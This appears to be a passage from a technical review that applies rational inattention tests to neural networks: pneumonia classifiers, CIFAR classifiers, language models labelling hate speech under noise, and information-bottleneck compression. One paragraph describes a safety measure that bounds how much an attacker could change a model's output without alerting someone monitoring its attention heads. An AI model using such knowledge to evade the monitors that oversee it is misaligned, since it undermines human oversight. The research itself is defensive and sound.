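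The penalty therefore penalises the use of information only when the reference lacks it. If the reference receives no input and tracks the policy's own average, the penalty applies to all the information the policy uses, as in MI-SARSA. In the usual fine-tuning of a language model, the reference receives the whole prompt, so using the prompt is not penalised in itself. The penalty can still preserve neglect, because if the reference model ignored some part of the prompt, the fine-tuned model is penalised for starting to use it, as it would be for any other change in its behaviour.

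## A pneumonia classifier retrained under different penalties

Developers train most neural networks without a penalty on information, but a network might still behave as if there were one. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) looked for such an implicit penalty in a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained the network under three objectives and compared what it learned under each.

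Economists who study people have to infer both how much a person values a correct answer and that person's cost of learning. With a network, the experimenter writes the objective, so only the cost of learning is unknown. This makes the test much stronger. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that when both are unknown, an agent that values all outcomes equally and learns at no cost fits any data.

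Changing the objective also shows whether the theory fits better with a fixed limit on information or with a penalty for using it, since the two versions' predictions differ only when the problem changes.

### Three objectives for one network

The network, CheXNeXt, is a deep convolutional network, a common design for images. Caplin and his co-authors used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3% have the label "pneumonia". They took these labels as the truth. For each X-ray the network gives a score a between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, the loss is

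L(a,y) = −β·y·ln a − (1 − β)(1 − y)·ln(1 − a)

The class weight β sets how much errors on pneumonia cases count. At β = 0.99, scoring a pneumonia case too low adds 99 times as much loss as an equally bad error on an X-ray without pneumonia. Developers use such weights when a disease is rare and missing it is dangerous. An earlier version of this network had a weight of about 0.99.

Caplin and colleagues used weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Training is partly random, so two runs with the same objective produce slightly different networks. To average out these differences, they trained at least 400 networks at each weight (the paper gives both 400 and 480). The final score for each X-ray is the mean score from 96 networks that had not trained on it. Below, "the 0.7 network" means all the networks trained at that weight.

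In the theory's terms, the state is whether the X-ray is labeled pneumonia, the action is the score, and the reward is the negative of the loss.

### Whether each score fits the belief behind it

A network can do badly because it learned little or because it makes poor use of what it learned. The test called no improving action switches (NIAS) checks for poor use. Take all the X-rays with score a, and let γ be the share of them that have pneumonia. The network passes if no other score a′, given to all of those X-rays at once, would lower their average loss:

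γ·L(a,1) + (1 − γ)·L(a,0) ≤ γ·L(a′,1) + (1 − γ)·L(a′,0)

The share γ serves as the belief on which the score is based. The test changes the score for the whole group because an outside observer can't know whether the network could have told the group's members apart.

For the weighted loss, only one score passes for each belief:

a = βγ / [βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)]

The odds given by the score should equal the odds given by the belief, multiplied by β/(1 − β), which is 2.33, 9 or 99 at the three weights. An X-ray with the average 1.27% chance of pneumonia should therefore score about 3%, 10% or 56%. The 56% score is optimal for the training objective, but a doctor who read it as the probability of pneumonia would greatly overestimate the risk.

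Caplin and his co-authors sorted the X-rays into ten groups by score and plotted the pneumonia rate in each group. At all three weights, the points lie close to the formula's curve. A companion paper, *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022), also inverts the formula to correct the scores, and the corrected scores match the pneumonia rates.

This evidence is visual and concerns averages over many networks. Single convolutional networks are often overconfident, and overconfident scores would fail the test. The 2025 paper suggests that these scores probably pass because they are averaged.

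### Tests for fixed capacity and for costly learning

The other two tests concern how much the network learned. Let G(m,n) be the average loss under objective m when using what network n learned. The experimenter first converts network n's scores into the best scores for objective m, so that only differences in learning remain.

Suppose first that the network has a fixed capacity: there is a set of things it is able to learn, and it learns whichever of them best serves its objective. Anything that one of the networks learned must be in that set. So no network should be beaten on its own objective by a network trained for another:

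G(m,m) ≤ G(m,n) for all m and n

In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) called the combination of this condition and NIAS "no improving switches" (NIS). They proved that behaviour fits some fixed capacity if and only if NIS holds. The result covers any fixed limit, including one on mutual information.

People failed this test in most of the visual tasks examined. In one re-analysed experiment, people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red. They were right 67% of the time for a reward of 5 points and 71% of the time for 40 points, so they could have earned more at the low reward by looking as carefully as they did at the high one. People did not clearly fail in a task that involved judging an angle, where higher rewards often did not improve their performance.

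Now suppose instead that learning has a pseudo-cost, K(n) for what network n learned. The requirement becomes

G(m,m) + K(m) ≤ G(m,n) + K(n)

A network may now lose to another on its own objective, provided that the other network's learning had a higher pseudo-cost. Since nobody observes K, this might seem able to excuse anything. But add up the inequalities for two networks and the pseudo-costs cancel:

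G(1,1) + G(2,2) ≤ G(1,2) + G(2,1)

The same holds for longer cycles. The condition of no improving attention cycles (NIAC) therefore requires that passing what the networks learned around a cycle of objectives never lowers the total loss. Caplin and the economist Mark Dean proved in 2015 that if behaviour meets both NIAS and NIAC, some cost of learning explains it.

Caplin and colleagues illustrate a failure with two objectives and these invented losses:

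| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Objective 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Network 2 does better under both objectives, so fixed capacity can't explain why training under objective 1 produced network 1. A pseudo-cost of learning can't explain it either. Under objective 1, the extra learning in network 2 would have reduced the loss by 1, so its extra pseudo-cost must be at least 1. Under objective 2, training produced network 2 even though the same learning reduced the loss by only 0.5, so the extra pseudo-cost can be at most 0.5. These conditions conflict because swapping the networks would cut the total loss from 1.5 to 1.

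If network 1 instead had a loss of 2 under objective 2, the extra learning would reduce the loss there by 1.5. Any extra pseudo-cost between 1 and 1.5 would then explain the results, and NIAC would hold even though fixed capacity would still fail. So NIAC can hold when one network is better than another under every objective, as long as the better one was trained under the objective where its extra learning reduces the loss more.

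### The network trained at 0.7 was best for every objective

The table gives the measured losses, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the loss of a network that learned nothing and gave every X-ray the same score, chosen to suit the objective. It follows from the loss formula and a pneumonia rate of 1.27%.

| Objective | 0.7 network | 0.9 network | 0.99 network | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
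| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 | 4.02 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 | 3.67 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 | 1.54 |

The network trained at β = 0.7 has the lowest loss in every row. A developer who wanted the best classifier for β = 0.99 would have done better to train at 0.7 and convert the scores afterwards. Under fixed capacity, this could not happen. Caplin and his co-authors rejected the fixed-capacity hypothesis at p = 0.001, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

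Within a row, the best and worst networks differ by only 0.4% at most. That figure somewhat understates the differences, because even the best network removes only 7% to 11% of the loss that remains with no learning. The gaps are 3% to 5% of that improvement.

Gaps this small could have other sources. The losses in the table depend on the conversion formula, which is exact only if the scores pass NIAS exactly. A slight scoring error in the 0.99 network would look like poorer learning and might not be visible in a plot. The p-value comes from redrawing X-rays, not retraining the networks, so it leaves out chance differences between the three groups of networks, although averaging over hundreds of runs should make these small.

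### How large the pseudo-cost would have to be

The data do not reject costly learning, and they put bounds on the pseudo-cost. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in the working-paper version of the study, found that it must be highest for the 0.7 network and lowest for the 0.99 network. In units of 0.00001 of loss, the bounds are:

- between 7.0 and 12.5 for the 0.7 network's pseudo-cost above that of the 0.99 network
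- between 4.5 and 9.9 for the 0.9 network's above that of the 0.99 network
- between 2.53 and 2.55 for the 0.7 network's above that of the 0.9 network.

The last range is so narrow because the data barely satisfy NIAC. Swapping the 0.7 and 0.9 networks would add 2.548 units of loss under one objective and save 2.529 under the other, so the condition holds by only 0.019 units. When Caplin and his co-authors redrew the X-rays at random, it held in only 53% of samples. A statistical test can't reject a condition that the estimates satisfy, but a rate near 50% is also what one would expect if the true values lay right on the boundary.

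They defend the test's power by pointing out that any other matching of the three networks to the three objectives would have failed. But that would be true of any three networks that passed, because, barring ties, only the matching with the lowest total loss satisfies NIAC. There are six possible matchings, so one chosen at random would pass one time in six.

The evidence for costly learning comes mostly from the 0.99 network. Every matching that assigns it to another objective adds at least 5.5 units of loss, far more than the 0.019 added by swapping the other two networks. The 0.99 network learned the least, and learning little does the least harm under its objective.

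This is because the most that learning could reduce the loss falls from 4.02 to 1.54 as β rises. That maximum equals the loss in the "no learning" column, since perfect knowledge would bring the loss to zero. It falls because almost 99% of the X-rays have no pneumonia label and their weight drops from 0.3 to 0.01. The networks thus learned more when more was at stake, consistent with the third prediction. Caplin and colleagues give much the same explanation.

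They do not claim that the pseudo-cost measures computing time or any other real resource. It may come from parts of the training procedure that respond to the loss, such as the rule for when to stop.

### What the scores leave open

NIAC tests whether at least one pseudo-cost fits. Caplin and his co-authors did not test whether mutual information does, and suggest this for future work. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network behaves as if learning had a cost, but not that this cost is mutual information.

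The simplest mutual-information cost would fit the network's scores badly. Suppose each nat the network learns about whether an X-ray has the pneumonia label adds λ to its loss. With equal class weights, the expected loss before this addition is half the remaining entropy, so each nat learned lowers it by exactly 0.5. The network should therefore learn everything if λ is below 0.5 and nothing if λ is above it. With more weight on pneumonia, the same calculation allows at most two different scores, and if there are two, the lower one must be exactly zero. The network's actual scores cover a range, and the pneumonia rate rises with the score.

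This does not rule out mutual information altogether. An X-ray may not contain enough evidence to settle the diagnosis, so the state could be the image itself instead of the label, in which case many different scores can be optimal. Testing that version would require the true probability of pneumonia for each image, which nobody knows.

The experiment also can't show which parts of an X-ray the network ignored. The tests use only scores and labels, so two networks that used different pixels could give identical results. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and a network can detect the drain instead of the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) studies this shortcut in the same X-ray collection. A pneumonia network might rely on a similar sign, and these tests would count it as knowledge about pneumonia.

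### Larger effects in later experiments

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found the same failure of fixed capacity on harder problems. They trained networks to choose among many diagnoses for an X-ray, with one diagnosis weighted 99 to 1 against each of the others. They also trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. In each case they used the weighted loss to compare weighted training with ordinary training followed by a conversion of the scores.

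Ordinary training produced a lower average weighted loss than weighted training in every comparison. The reduction was 7.0% when the favoured diagnosis was pneumonia, between 1.4% and 6.2% for three other conditions, 27% for cats in CIFAR-10, and 15% for maple trees in CIFAR-100. In all but one of these comparisons, the worst of five ordinary runs beat the best of five weighted runs. Final classifications improved less, by 5.8% for pneumonia and not at all for two of the other conditions.

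These results strengthen the case against fixed capacity, but they don't test costly learning. Testing NIAC would also require comparing the two kinds of network on the unweighted loss, but Autor and his co-authors report only the weighted objectives.

Their explanation is that heavy weighting leaves less to gain from learning. For example, the CIFAR-10 experiment has ten equally common classes, and Autor and his co-authors scaled the weights so that a network that scores every class at 10% has a loss of 2.30 with or without weighting. Under the weighted loss, a network can cut this to 0.47 without looking at any picture, by scoring "cat" at 92% every time. Learning from the pictures can then reduce the loss by at most 0.47, instead of 2.30.

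If that were a matter of costs and benefits, larger weights should fix it, just as higher stakes make a rationally inattentive agent learn more. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) models costly training in which scale matters in this way, and shows that large enough weights could even increase learning. Autor and colleagues argue that scaling up the weights would not help in practice, because engineers would offset it by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If they are right, the network does not trade loss against a fixed cost of information. Retraining the network with both weights multiplied by ten and everything else unchanged would test this directly.

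Statistical noise might also explain the results, because heavy weights make training depend on a few examples. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. This gives an effective size of 98% of the X-rays at β = 0.7, 60% at 0.9 and 4% at 0.99. The networks' performance falls in the same order. Such noise would differ from a pseudo-cost because it changes with the weights, while a pseudo-cost has to be the same function under every objective.

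Autor and his co-authors reject a similar explanation because ordinary training did worse than weighted training when they left its scores unconverted. That objection seems weak, because unconverted scores are suited to a different objective and would do badly however much the network had learned.

Weighted training can also do better than ordinary training with adjusted outputs. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) trained small linear models on 500 examples and found that objectives that accounted for the severity of errors consistently did better when errors were scored by severity. In one two-class problem, where one error was five times as bad as the other, weighted training gave a loss of 0.364, against 0.395 for ordinary training with adjusted outputs. A linear model often can't estimate the probabilities well everywhere,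 so it helps to train it to be accurate where errors matter most, as a learner with fixed capacity should be.

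## Behavioural tests on image classifiers and language models

The pneumonia experiment could test for a cost of learning because Caplin and his co-authors wrote the network's objective and could change it. Other researchers have concluded from outputs alone that networks are rationally inattentive. They use the same two conditions, NIAS (each output is the best choice given the belief behind it) and NIAC (reassigning what the networks learned among their objectives never raises the total reward). *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that economists usually apply these conditions where they know people's prior beliefs and payoffs. Without a known reward, researchers have to infer one from the same outputs they are testing.

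### A separate utility function for each network

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, tested 200 convolutional networks of five designs on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They compared networks of the same design trained for 10, 20, ..., 200 passes through the training data. They summarised each network k as a ten-by-ten table, p_k(a|x), of the average probability that the network assigns to label a on test images of class x.

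For each network, they then looked for a utility function u_k(x,a), which is a reward for each pair of class and label, and a cost c_k. These had to satisfy

Σₓ p_k(x|a) [u_k(x,b) − u_k(x,a)] ≤ 0 for all labels a and b

Σₐ max_b Σₓ p_j(x,a) u_k(x,b) − c_j ≤ Σₓ,ₐ p_k(x,a) u_k(x,a) − c_k for all networks j and k

The first line is NIAS and the second is NIAC. Every group of networks satisfied both conditions, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy concluded that deep image classifiers behave like rationally inattentive decision-makers.

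But the trivial agent mentioned earlier, which values all outcomes equally, satisfies these inequalities. If every utility is 1 and every cost is 0.5, the first line becomes 0 ≤ 0 and the second becomes 0.5 ≤ 0.5, whatever the numbers in the tables. The test allows these values, so any data would pass, even data from a network that labelled images at random. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge a similar trivial solution, with all utilities and costs at zero, and also report the margin by which the networks pass.

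### What the margins add

The margin is the largest amount by which all the inequalities can hold at once, after adjusting for the size of the utilities. Requiring a positive margin rules out the constant utility, whose margin is zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* recommends this requirement for that reason when neither the utility nor the cost is known.

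A margin rules out little else, however, as one particular choice of utility and cost shows:

u_k(x,a) = ln p_k(x|a), and c_k = the mutual information between class and label in network k

With this choice, NIAS holds with a margin equal to the KL divergence between the network's beliefs after labels a and b. The margin for NIAC is the average KL divergence from each of network j's beliefs to the nearest of network k's. Both margins are positive unless two labels of one network carry the same belief, or two networks have the same set of beliefs. The utilities and costs can be brought into the allowed range by adding a constant to the utilities and rescaling both. So almost any data pass with a positive margin, using a cost that is exactly mutual information. When the utility can be chosen freely, the test can't show that a cost exists, let alone which cost it is.

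For example, a network might label 80% of cats "dog" and 80% of dogs "cat". The test would treat this network as preferring to call cats dogs, and would give it the same margin as a network that labels 80% of each animal correctly.

The margin mainly measures how much the labels reveal about the classes and how much the networks differ. In the reported results, it averages 0.0122 for the three more recent designs and 0.0035 for the older LeNet and AlexNet, as one would expect if the newer designs' labels were more informative.

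Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also ran a stricter test, in which all the networks in a group share one utility function but each has its own information price. The margins were about 20 times smaller but still positive. Networks could fail this test, but any reasonably good classifier can satisfy its NIAS condition. A reward of 1 for each correct label satisfies the condition as long as the images that a network calls "cat" are more often cats than any other class, and likewise for the other labels.

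With a separate weight on the information cost for each network, the NIAC condition rules out almost nothing. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show theoretically that giving each decision problem its own weight weakens NIAC. Here, any set of different accuracies satisfies it, because we can choose an information cost that rises ever more steeply with accuracy, then weight it for each network so that the cost of a little more accuracy equals its benefit.

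The inferred utilities also change for no obvious reason. From one group of VGG16 networks, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy infer a utility of 171 for recognising trucks and 1.4 for ships, which they interpret as giving trucks about 100 times the priority. In another group, which differed only in how quickly the learning rate fell during training, the utilities were 12 for trucks and 146 for ships. Many utility functions probably fit equally well and the procedure returned different ones, since this change in training is unlikely to have reversed the networks' priorities.

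### Predicting accuracy between known settings

The study's most practical claim is that the fitted model predicts the accuracy of networks "trained with arbitrary parameters" to better than 94%. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tested this by training networks on images with added random noise, at eleven noise variances from 1.0 to 2.0, and fitting a utility to each network. For each of the ten variances halfway between these, they averaged the utilities of the two neighbouring networks, computed the best policy for that average given the fitted cost, and used that policy to predict the accuracy of a network trained at that variance.

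The 94% figure comes from the largest average error for any class and design, which was 5.9 percentage points. Averaged over classes, the errors ranged from 2.7 to 4.1 points.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy already knew the accuracy at a slightly lower and a slightly higher noise level, so they could have made a prediction without any theory by averaging the two. They compare their method only with interpolating the networks' weights, which they call intractable, so it is unclear whether the theory improves on the simple average. The result is therefore weak evidence that rational inattention predicts behaviour in advance, though errors of this size would be impressive for a new dataset or a new design.

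### Language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, applied the same inequalities to language models. In their agent, a language model converts a text into a few simple answers, and a "Bayesian engine" uses them to update a belief and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The method also works for a language model on its own, since it needs only pairs of true states and actions.

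In their example, an agent built on the open model LLaMA assigned texts to six levels of hate speech. They used 200 pairs of true and assigned levels to compute the utility function with the largest margin. The utilities were higher for correct labels than for most errors, and highest for correctly labelling the most toxic texts. They conclude that language-model agents act as rationally inattentive Bayesian decision-makers.

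The objection to free utilities applies equally here. Jain and Krishnamurthy note that trivial utilities can pass the test, so they choose utilities that maximise the margin, but almost any informative labels have a positive margin. The data are also sparse, with only 200 pairs to cover 36 combinations of true and assigned level. In the agents that they build themselves, the engine maximises expected utility by design, so these agents should pass NIAS whenever the engine's probabilities are accurate, however the language model inside them works. The utilities are best read as a summary of which levels the agent labelled correctly.

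### Hate speech with typing noise

Zhao and Abdi (2026), in *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, assume a utility of r for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, rather than leaving utilities free. This lets them fit the mutual-information model itself and estimate an information price for each language model.

The researchers took 400 online comments, half of them hate speech, and asked GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini-2.5 and Gemini-2.0 to label each as hate speech or not. They repeated this at eleven noise levels from n = 0 to n = 1, where n is the probability that each word is altered by shuffling, replacing, deleting or inserting letters.

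Their model assumes that noise makes a hateful text look harmless with probability q, and never makes a harmless text look hateful. The language model is rationally inattentive to how the text now looks. Write E for exp(r/λ). The default probability of the label "not hate speech" is then

P(not hate) = [(1 + q)E − (1 − q)] / [2(E − 1)], with a maximum of 1

This is the formula from the example of sound and faulty parts, with a prior of (1 + q)/2 that a text looks harmless. The logit rule then gives P₁ and P₂, the probabilities of the matching label for texts that look harmless and texts that look hateful. Measured against the original labels, accuracy is

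½(1 − q)(P₁ + P₂) + ½q, with q = min(αn^β, 1)

Zhao and Abdi set r = 1 and fitted six parameters: α, β and one price for each language model. They then repeated this with 1,000 texts and three mixtures of noise. The table gives the estimated prices.

| Model | 400 texts, equal mixture | 1,000 texts, equal mixture | 1,000 texts, mostly replacing | 1,000 texts, mostly shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
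| GPT-3.5 | 0.559 | 0.461 | 0.416 | 0.461 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.625 | 0.345 | 0.399 | 0.380 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.68 | 0.556 | 0.540 | 0.518 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.85 | 0.596 | 0.594 | 0.589 |

Zhao and Abdi interpret a higher price as paying less attention to the text. By that reading, GPT-3.5 is the most attentive of the four models in the first experiment, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.2. In the larger experiment, GPT-5.2 is the most attentive under all three mixtures. Zhao and Abdi emphasise that each model's price changes little between mixtures. But with the mixture unchanged, the estimate for GPT-5.2 was 45% lower with 1,000 texts than with 400, so the price isn't yet a dependable property of the model.

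On clean text the formula reduces to an accuracy of E/(1 + E), so the estimated λ is largely accuracy on a different scale. A language model that reads every word but disagrees with the annotators about what counts as hate speech would get a high estimate. So would a model with a lower r, the value of a correct label, because the data determine only the ratio r/λ.

### How well the formula fits

Zhao and Abdi plot the fitted curves against the measured accuracies and report close agreement for all four models. They fit 44 accuracies with six parameters. Four parameters set the heights of the curves, one for each model, and α and β set the shape the curves share. Because the accuracies form four falling curves, many other functions with a separate height for each curve and a flexible shared shape would probably fit about as well.

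The formula doesn't closely match the reported results for GPT-5.2. The model's label frequencies, which the paper lists at every noise level, imply accuracies of 88.5% on clean text, 83.5% at n = 0.5 and 59.5% at n = 1. With the reported estimates, the formula gives 83.2%, 71.8% and 56.4%. Its predictions are too low at all eleven noise levels, and a lower price would reduce every error, so the reported price can't be the best fit to these accuracies. Clean text alone would imply a price of about 0.49, below the 0.559 reported for GPT-3.5, so the first experiment's ranking of the two models is doubtful.

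The same frequencies contain some better evidence for the theory, which Zhao and Abdi do not discuss. As noise rose, the share of hateful texts that GPT-5.2 flagged fell from 89% to 21%, but the share of flagged texts that were hateful stayed between 83% and 91%. Beliefs that stay nearly fixed while error rates change distinguish rational inattention from a sensor of fixed quality.

The same pattern could have a simpler explanation. The language model may flag a text when it recognises certain offensive words, and noise may make those words unreadable equally often in hateful and harmless texts. Correct flags and false alarms would then fall by the same proportion, so the share of flags that are correct would stay the same. False alarms did fall, from 12% of harmless texts to 2%. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would have to change the share of hateful texts while keeping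 the texts readable.

### What a classifier would have to do to fail

Zhao and Abdi did not test NIAC. They explain that only the noise changed between conditions, which in their model changes the prior but not the reward, and NIAC can only be tested when the reward varies. Their study therefore does not test whether the models trade accuracy against a cost of learning. An experiment could test this by varying the reward, for instance by making a missed hateful text count ten times as much as a false alarm in some conditions and equally in others.

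They did test NIAS. Because they could not observe q, they used the strictest version of the condition, which assumes that q = 1:

P(not hate | harmless) ≥ [P(not hate | hateful) + 2] / 3

The classifier must therefore flag hateful texts at least three times as often as harmless ones. GPT-5.2 did so at every noise level, and its lowest ratio was 4.8. Zhao and Abdi found no significant violation by the other three models.

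A classifier would fail only if it flagged harmless texts more than a third as often as hateful ones. If noise hides nothing, the true condition is weaker, and a classifier would fail only if it flagged harmless texts more often than hateful ones. A fixed list of slurs that catches 30% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would pass easily, although it does not weigh the value of information against anything. Passing NIAS therefore shows that the labels are useful under the assumed reward, but it is not evidence about attention.

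Submitting the texts in batches may also have made passing easier. The researchers noticed that a language model that finds one hateful text becomes more likely to flag the others in its batch. To limit this, they grouped only texts with the same true label. But one obvious case of hate speech can then lead the model to flag the less obvious ones correctly. Batching also makes errors within a batch depend on one another, so significance tests that treat the texts as independent may overstate the evidence.

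### Is transformer attention a form of rational inattention?

Some researchers argue that transformers are rationally inattentive by construction. Jain and Krishnamurthy call self-attention "a special type of rational inattention mechanism", because it gives more weight to the relevant parts of the input. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, offer a mathematical version of this argument. An attention head, one of the many units that compute attention weights, gives each earlier position i in the text a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights αᵢ. Nguyen and Zhu show that these weights maximise

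Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ − τ Σᵢ αᵢ ln αᵢ

where τ is a constant called the temperature. The solution makes αᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ), which resembles the logit rule.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the formula has no learned default and its second term is an entropy bonus. In the wage-setting experiment, such a bonus behaved very differently from a mutual-information penalty. For example, a head that always puts all its weight on the first of four positions, whatever the text, would incur no mutual-information penalty, but it would receive the lowest possible entropy bonus, 1.39τ less than an even spread would.

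Any transformer would also fit this description, because any set of positive weights that sum to one maximises the expression for some scores. The scores are whatever the network computes, not rewards that an observer could measure separately. The temperature isn't a penalty that the network responds to, either. In the models that Nguyen and Zhu tested, it is 8, the square root of the number of dimensions (64) in each head's calculations, and doubling all the scores would have the same effect as halving the temperature.

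Nguyen and Zhu use the link to build a safety measure. For each head, they compute

τ ln Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) − maxᵢ sᵢ

Each head's value is close to zero when one position has nearly all the weight and largest when the weight is spread evenly. They interpret low values as close to full rationality, although an even spread may be right when many words matter. The safety measure is the largest KL divergence that a limited change to the model's input can cause in its output while a weighted average of the head values stays below a chosen threshold. The smaller this divergence is, the less an attacker could change the output without alerting someone who monitors the heads.

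They tested the measure on two small, old models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, which completed ambiguous sentences with an adjective. Several changes with large effects on GPT-2 stayed close to or below the threshold, while many of the most damaging changes to GPT-Neo-125M exceeded it. The measure can thus distinguish the two models, but it uses only attention scores and output probabilities, so its results don't depend on the comparison between attention and rational inattention.

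Nguyen and Zhu's own analysis also shows why attention weights are a poor guide to what a network ignores. In some transformers, a change to the input can alter the output while leaving every attention weight in a layer unchanged, because the weights determine only how a head mixes information from different positions, not what that information is.

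## Compression in networks trained without an information penalty

A network might discard information about its input even though developers rarely penalise it for keeping that information. Small starting weights, noise from random batches of data, or stopping training early can lead training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Machine-learning researchers call this implicit regularisation, and it may be the source of the pneumonia network's pseudo-cost.

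Implicit regularisation does not always act like a penalty on information. Suppose a linear model learns to predict a quantity that always equals its first input, which has a variance of 1. Its second input is a copy of the first plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Rational inattention implies that the model should ignore the copy under any positive penalty. But if training starts from zero weights and adjusts them in small steps, the weight on the copy rises to 0.40 before falling back towards zero. If training stopped at that peak, when the weight on the original is 0.50, the model would rely heavily on a redundant input.

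### The information bottleneck

Much of the research on this question uses the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. Let X be a network's input, Y the target it must predict, and T an internal representation, such as the activity of one layer. The information bottleneck is the problem of choosing a representation that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

The first term is the information the representation holds about the input, and the second is the information it holds about the target. A larger β puts more weight on prediction.

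This is mathematically a special case of Sims's problem. Suppose an agent's action is to announce probabilities for Y, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that occurs. Its average reward is then I(T;Y) minus a constant, so it faces the bottleneck problem with an information price λ of 1/β. The solution also has the form of the logit rule:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β·KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x)

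Representing input x as t has a high reward when t leads to nearly the same prediction as x itself.

The information bottleneck always rewards better prediction, whereas in Sims's problem information has no value unless it changes an action. The bottleneck also penalizes information in the representation, while Sims's problem penalizes information in the action. These amounts are the same for an optimal agent, because it never keeps more than one signal per action. In a network, the action can't contain more information about the input than an earlier layer does, but it can contain far less. For example, a network could retain its whole input in every layer except the last and still give the same answer to every input.

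### The dispute over a compression phase

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. The networks had up to seven hidden layers of tanh neurons, whose S-shaped response levels off at −1 and 1. The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input over a much longer second phase. They ended on or very close to the information bottleneck's optimum.

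Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss of information to stochastic gradient descent, which bases each training step on a random batch of examples. Once the network made few errors, the noise in these steps outweighed the signal, and the weights drifted at random among settings that fit the data. They believed this compression was largely why the networks did not overfit. If they were right, ordinary training would act like an information penalty.

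Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019, first published in 2018) challenged each part of this account in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the compression phase with tanh neurons, but it disappeared when they used ReLU, a more common function that is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. Tanh networks also compressed about as much when each step used the whole dataset, which removes the sampling noise. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and others compressed but did not generalise well.

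The disagreement comes from how researchers measure information in a deterministic network, which always turns the same input into the same activity. If the inputs are continuous, the true mutual information between the input and a layer's activity is generally infinite. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, it is exactly 12 bits for any layer that responds differently to each one, both before and after training. To get a number that changes during training, researchers usually divide each neuron's range of activity into bins and treat all activity within a bin as identical.

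Saxe and colleagues show the effect with a single neuron that receives a normally distributed input x and outputs tanh(wx). They measure information by sorting the outputs into 30 bins. When the weight w is 0.1, most outputs fall in a few central bins, and the measured information is about 2.6 bits. When w is 1, the outputs spread over the whole range, and the measured information is about 4.9 bits. When w is very large, nearly every output lands in the first or last bin, and the measured information falls towards 1 bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information can rise and then fall even though the neuron still gives every input a different output.

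Later research linked the measured fall in mutual information to clustering. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments on networks with internal noise, where mutual information is well defined. It fell during training because the representations of inputs with the same label moved closer together. Deterministic networks cluster their inputs in the same way, although they lose no information. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, similarly reports that the measured fall is essentially geometric.

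One of Saxe and colleagues' results is closer to what rational inattention predicts. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part, even as their total information about the input rose. This loss happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase. The result is only weak evidence of an information cost. Responding to irrelevant inputs makes predictions worse, so training favors ignoring them even without such a cost.

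A layer can also lose detail because of its shape. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well they could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the recoverable share of the input's variance fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. The share depended strongly on how many outputs a layer had relative to the variety in its input. Layers with trained weights did not consistently preserve less than layers with random weights, so a loss of detail alone is not evidence that training taught a network to ignore anything.

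### Two phases in language-model training

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the same two phases in large language models. Sorting every neuron's activity into bins would take too much memory in a model of this size, so they used a cheaper estimator:

1. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through a model and recorded the hidden vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in every layer.
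2. They compared each vector's direction with 100 random directions, and turned the similarities into 100 shares that sum to one.
3. They averaged the shares over all tokens and computed the entropy. They then did the same for each distinct token, for example every occurrence of "dog".
4. They subtracted the average entropy for individual tokens from the entropy for all tokens. The difference estimates I(X;T), because it measures how much knowing the input token narrows down the vector's direction. Grouping the vectors by the token that comes next gives I(T;Y).

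They also repeated the procedure with sequences of two, three and four tokens in place of single ones.

OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, went through both phases. Early in training, its hidden vectors gained information about the next token. As its prediction error levelled off, the vectors lost information about the input token but kept their information about the next one. A 32-billion-parameter version changed in a similar way.

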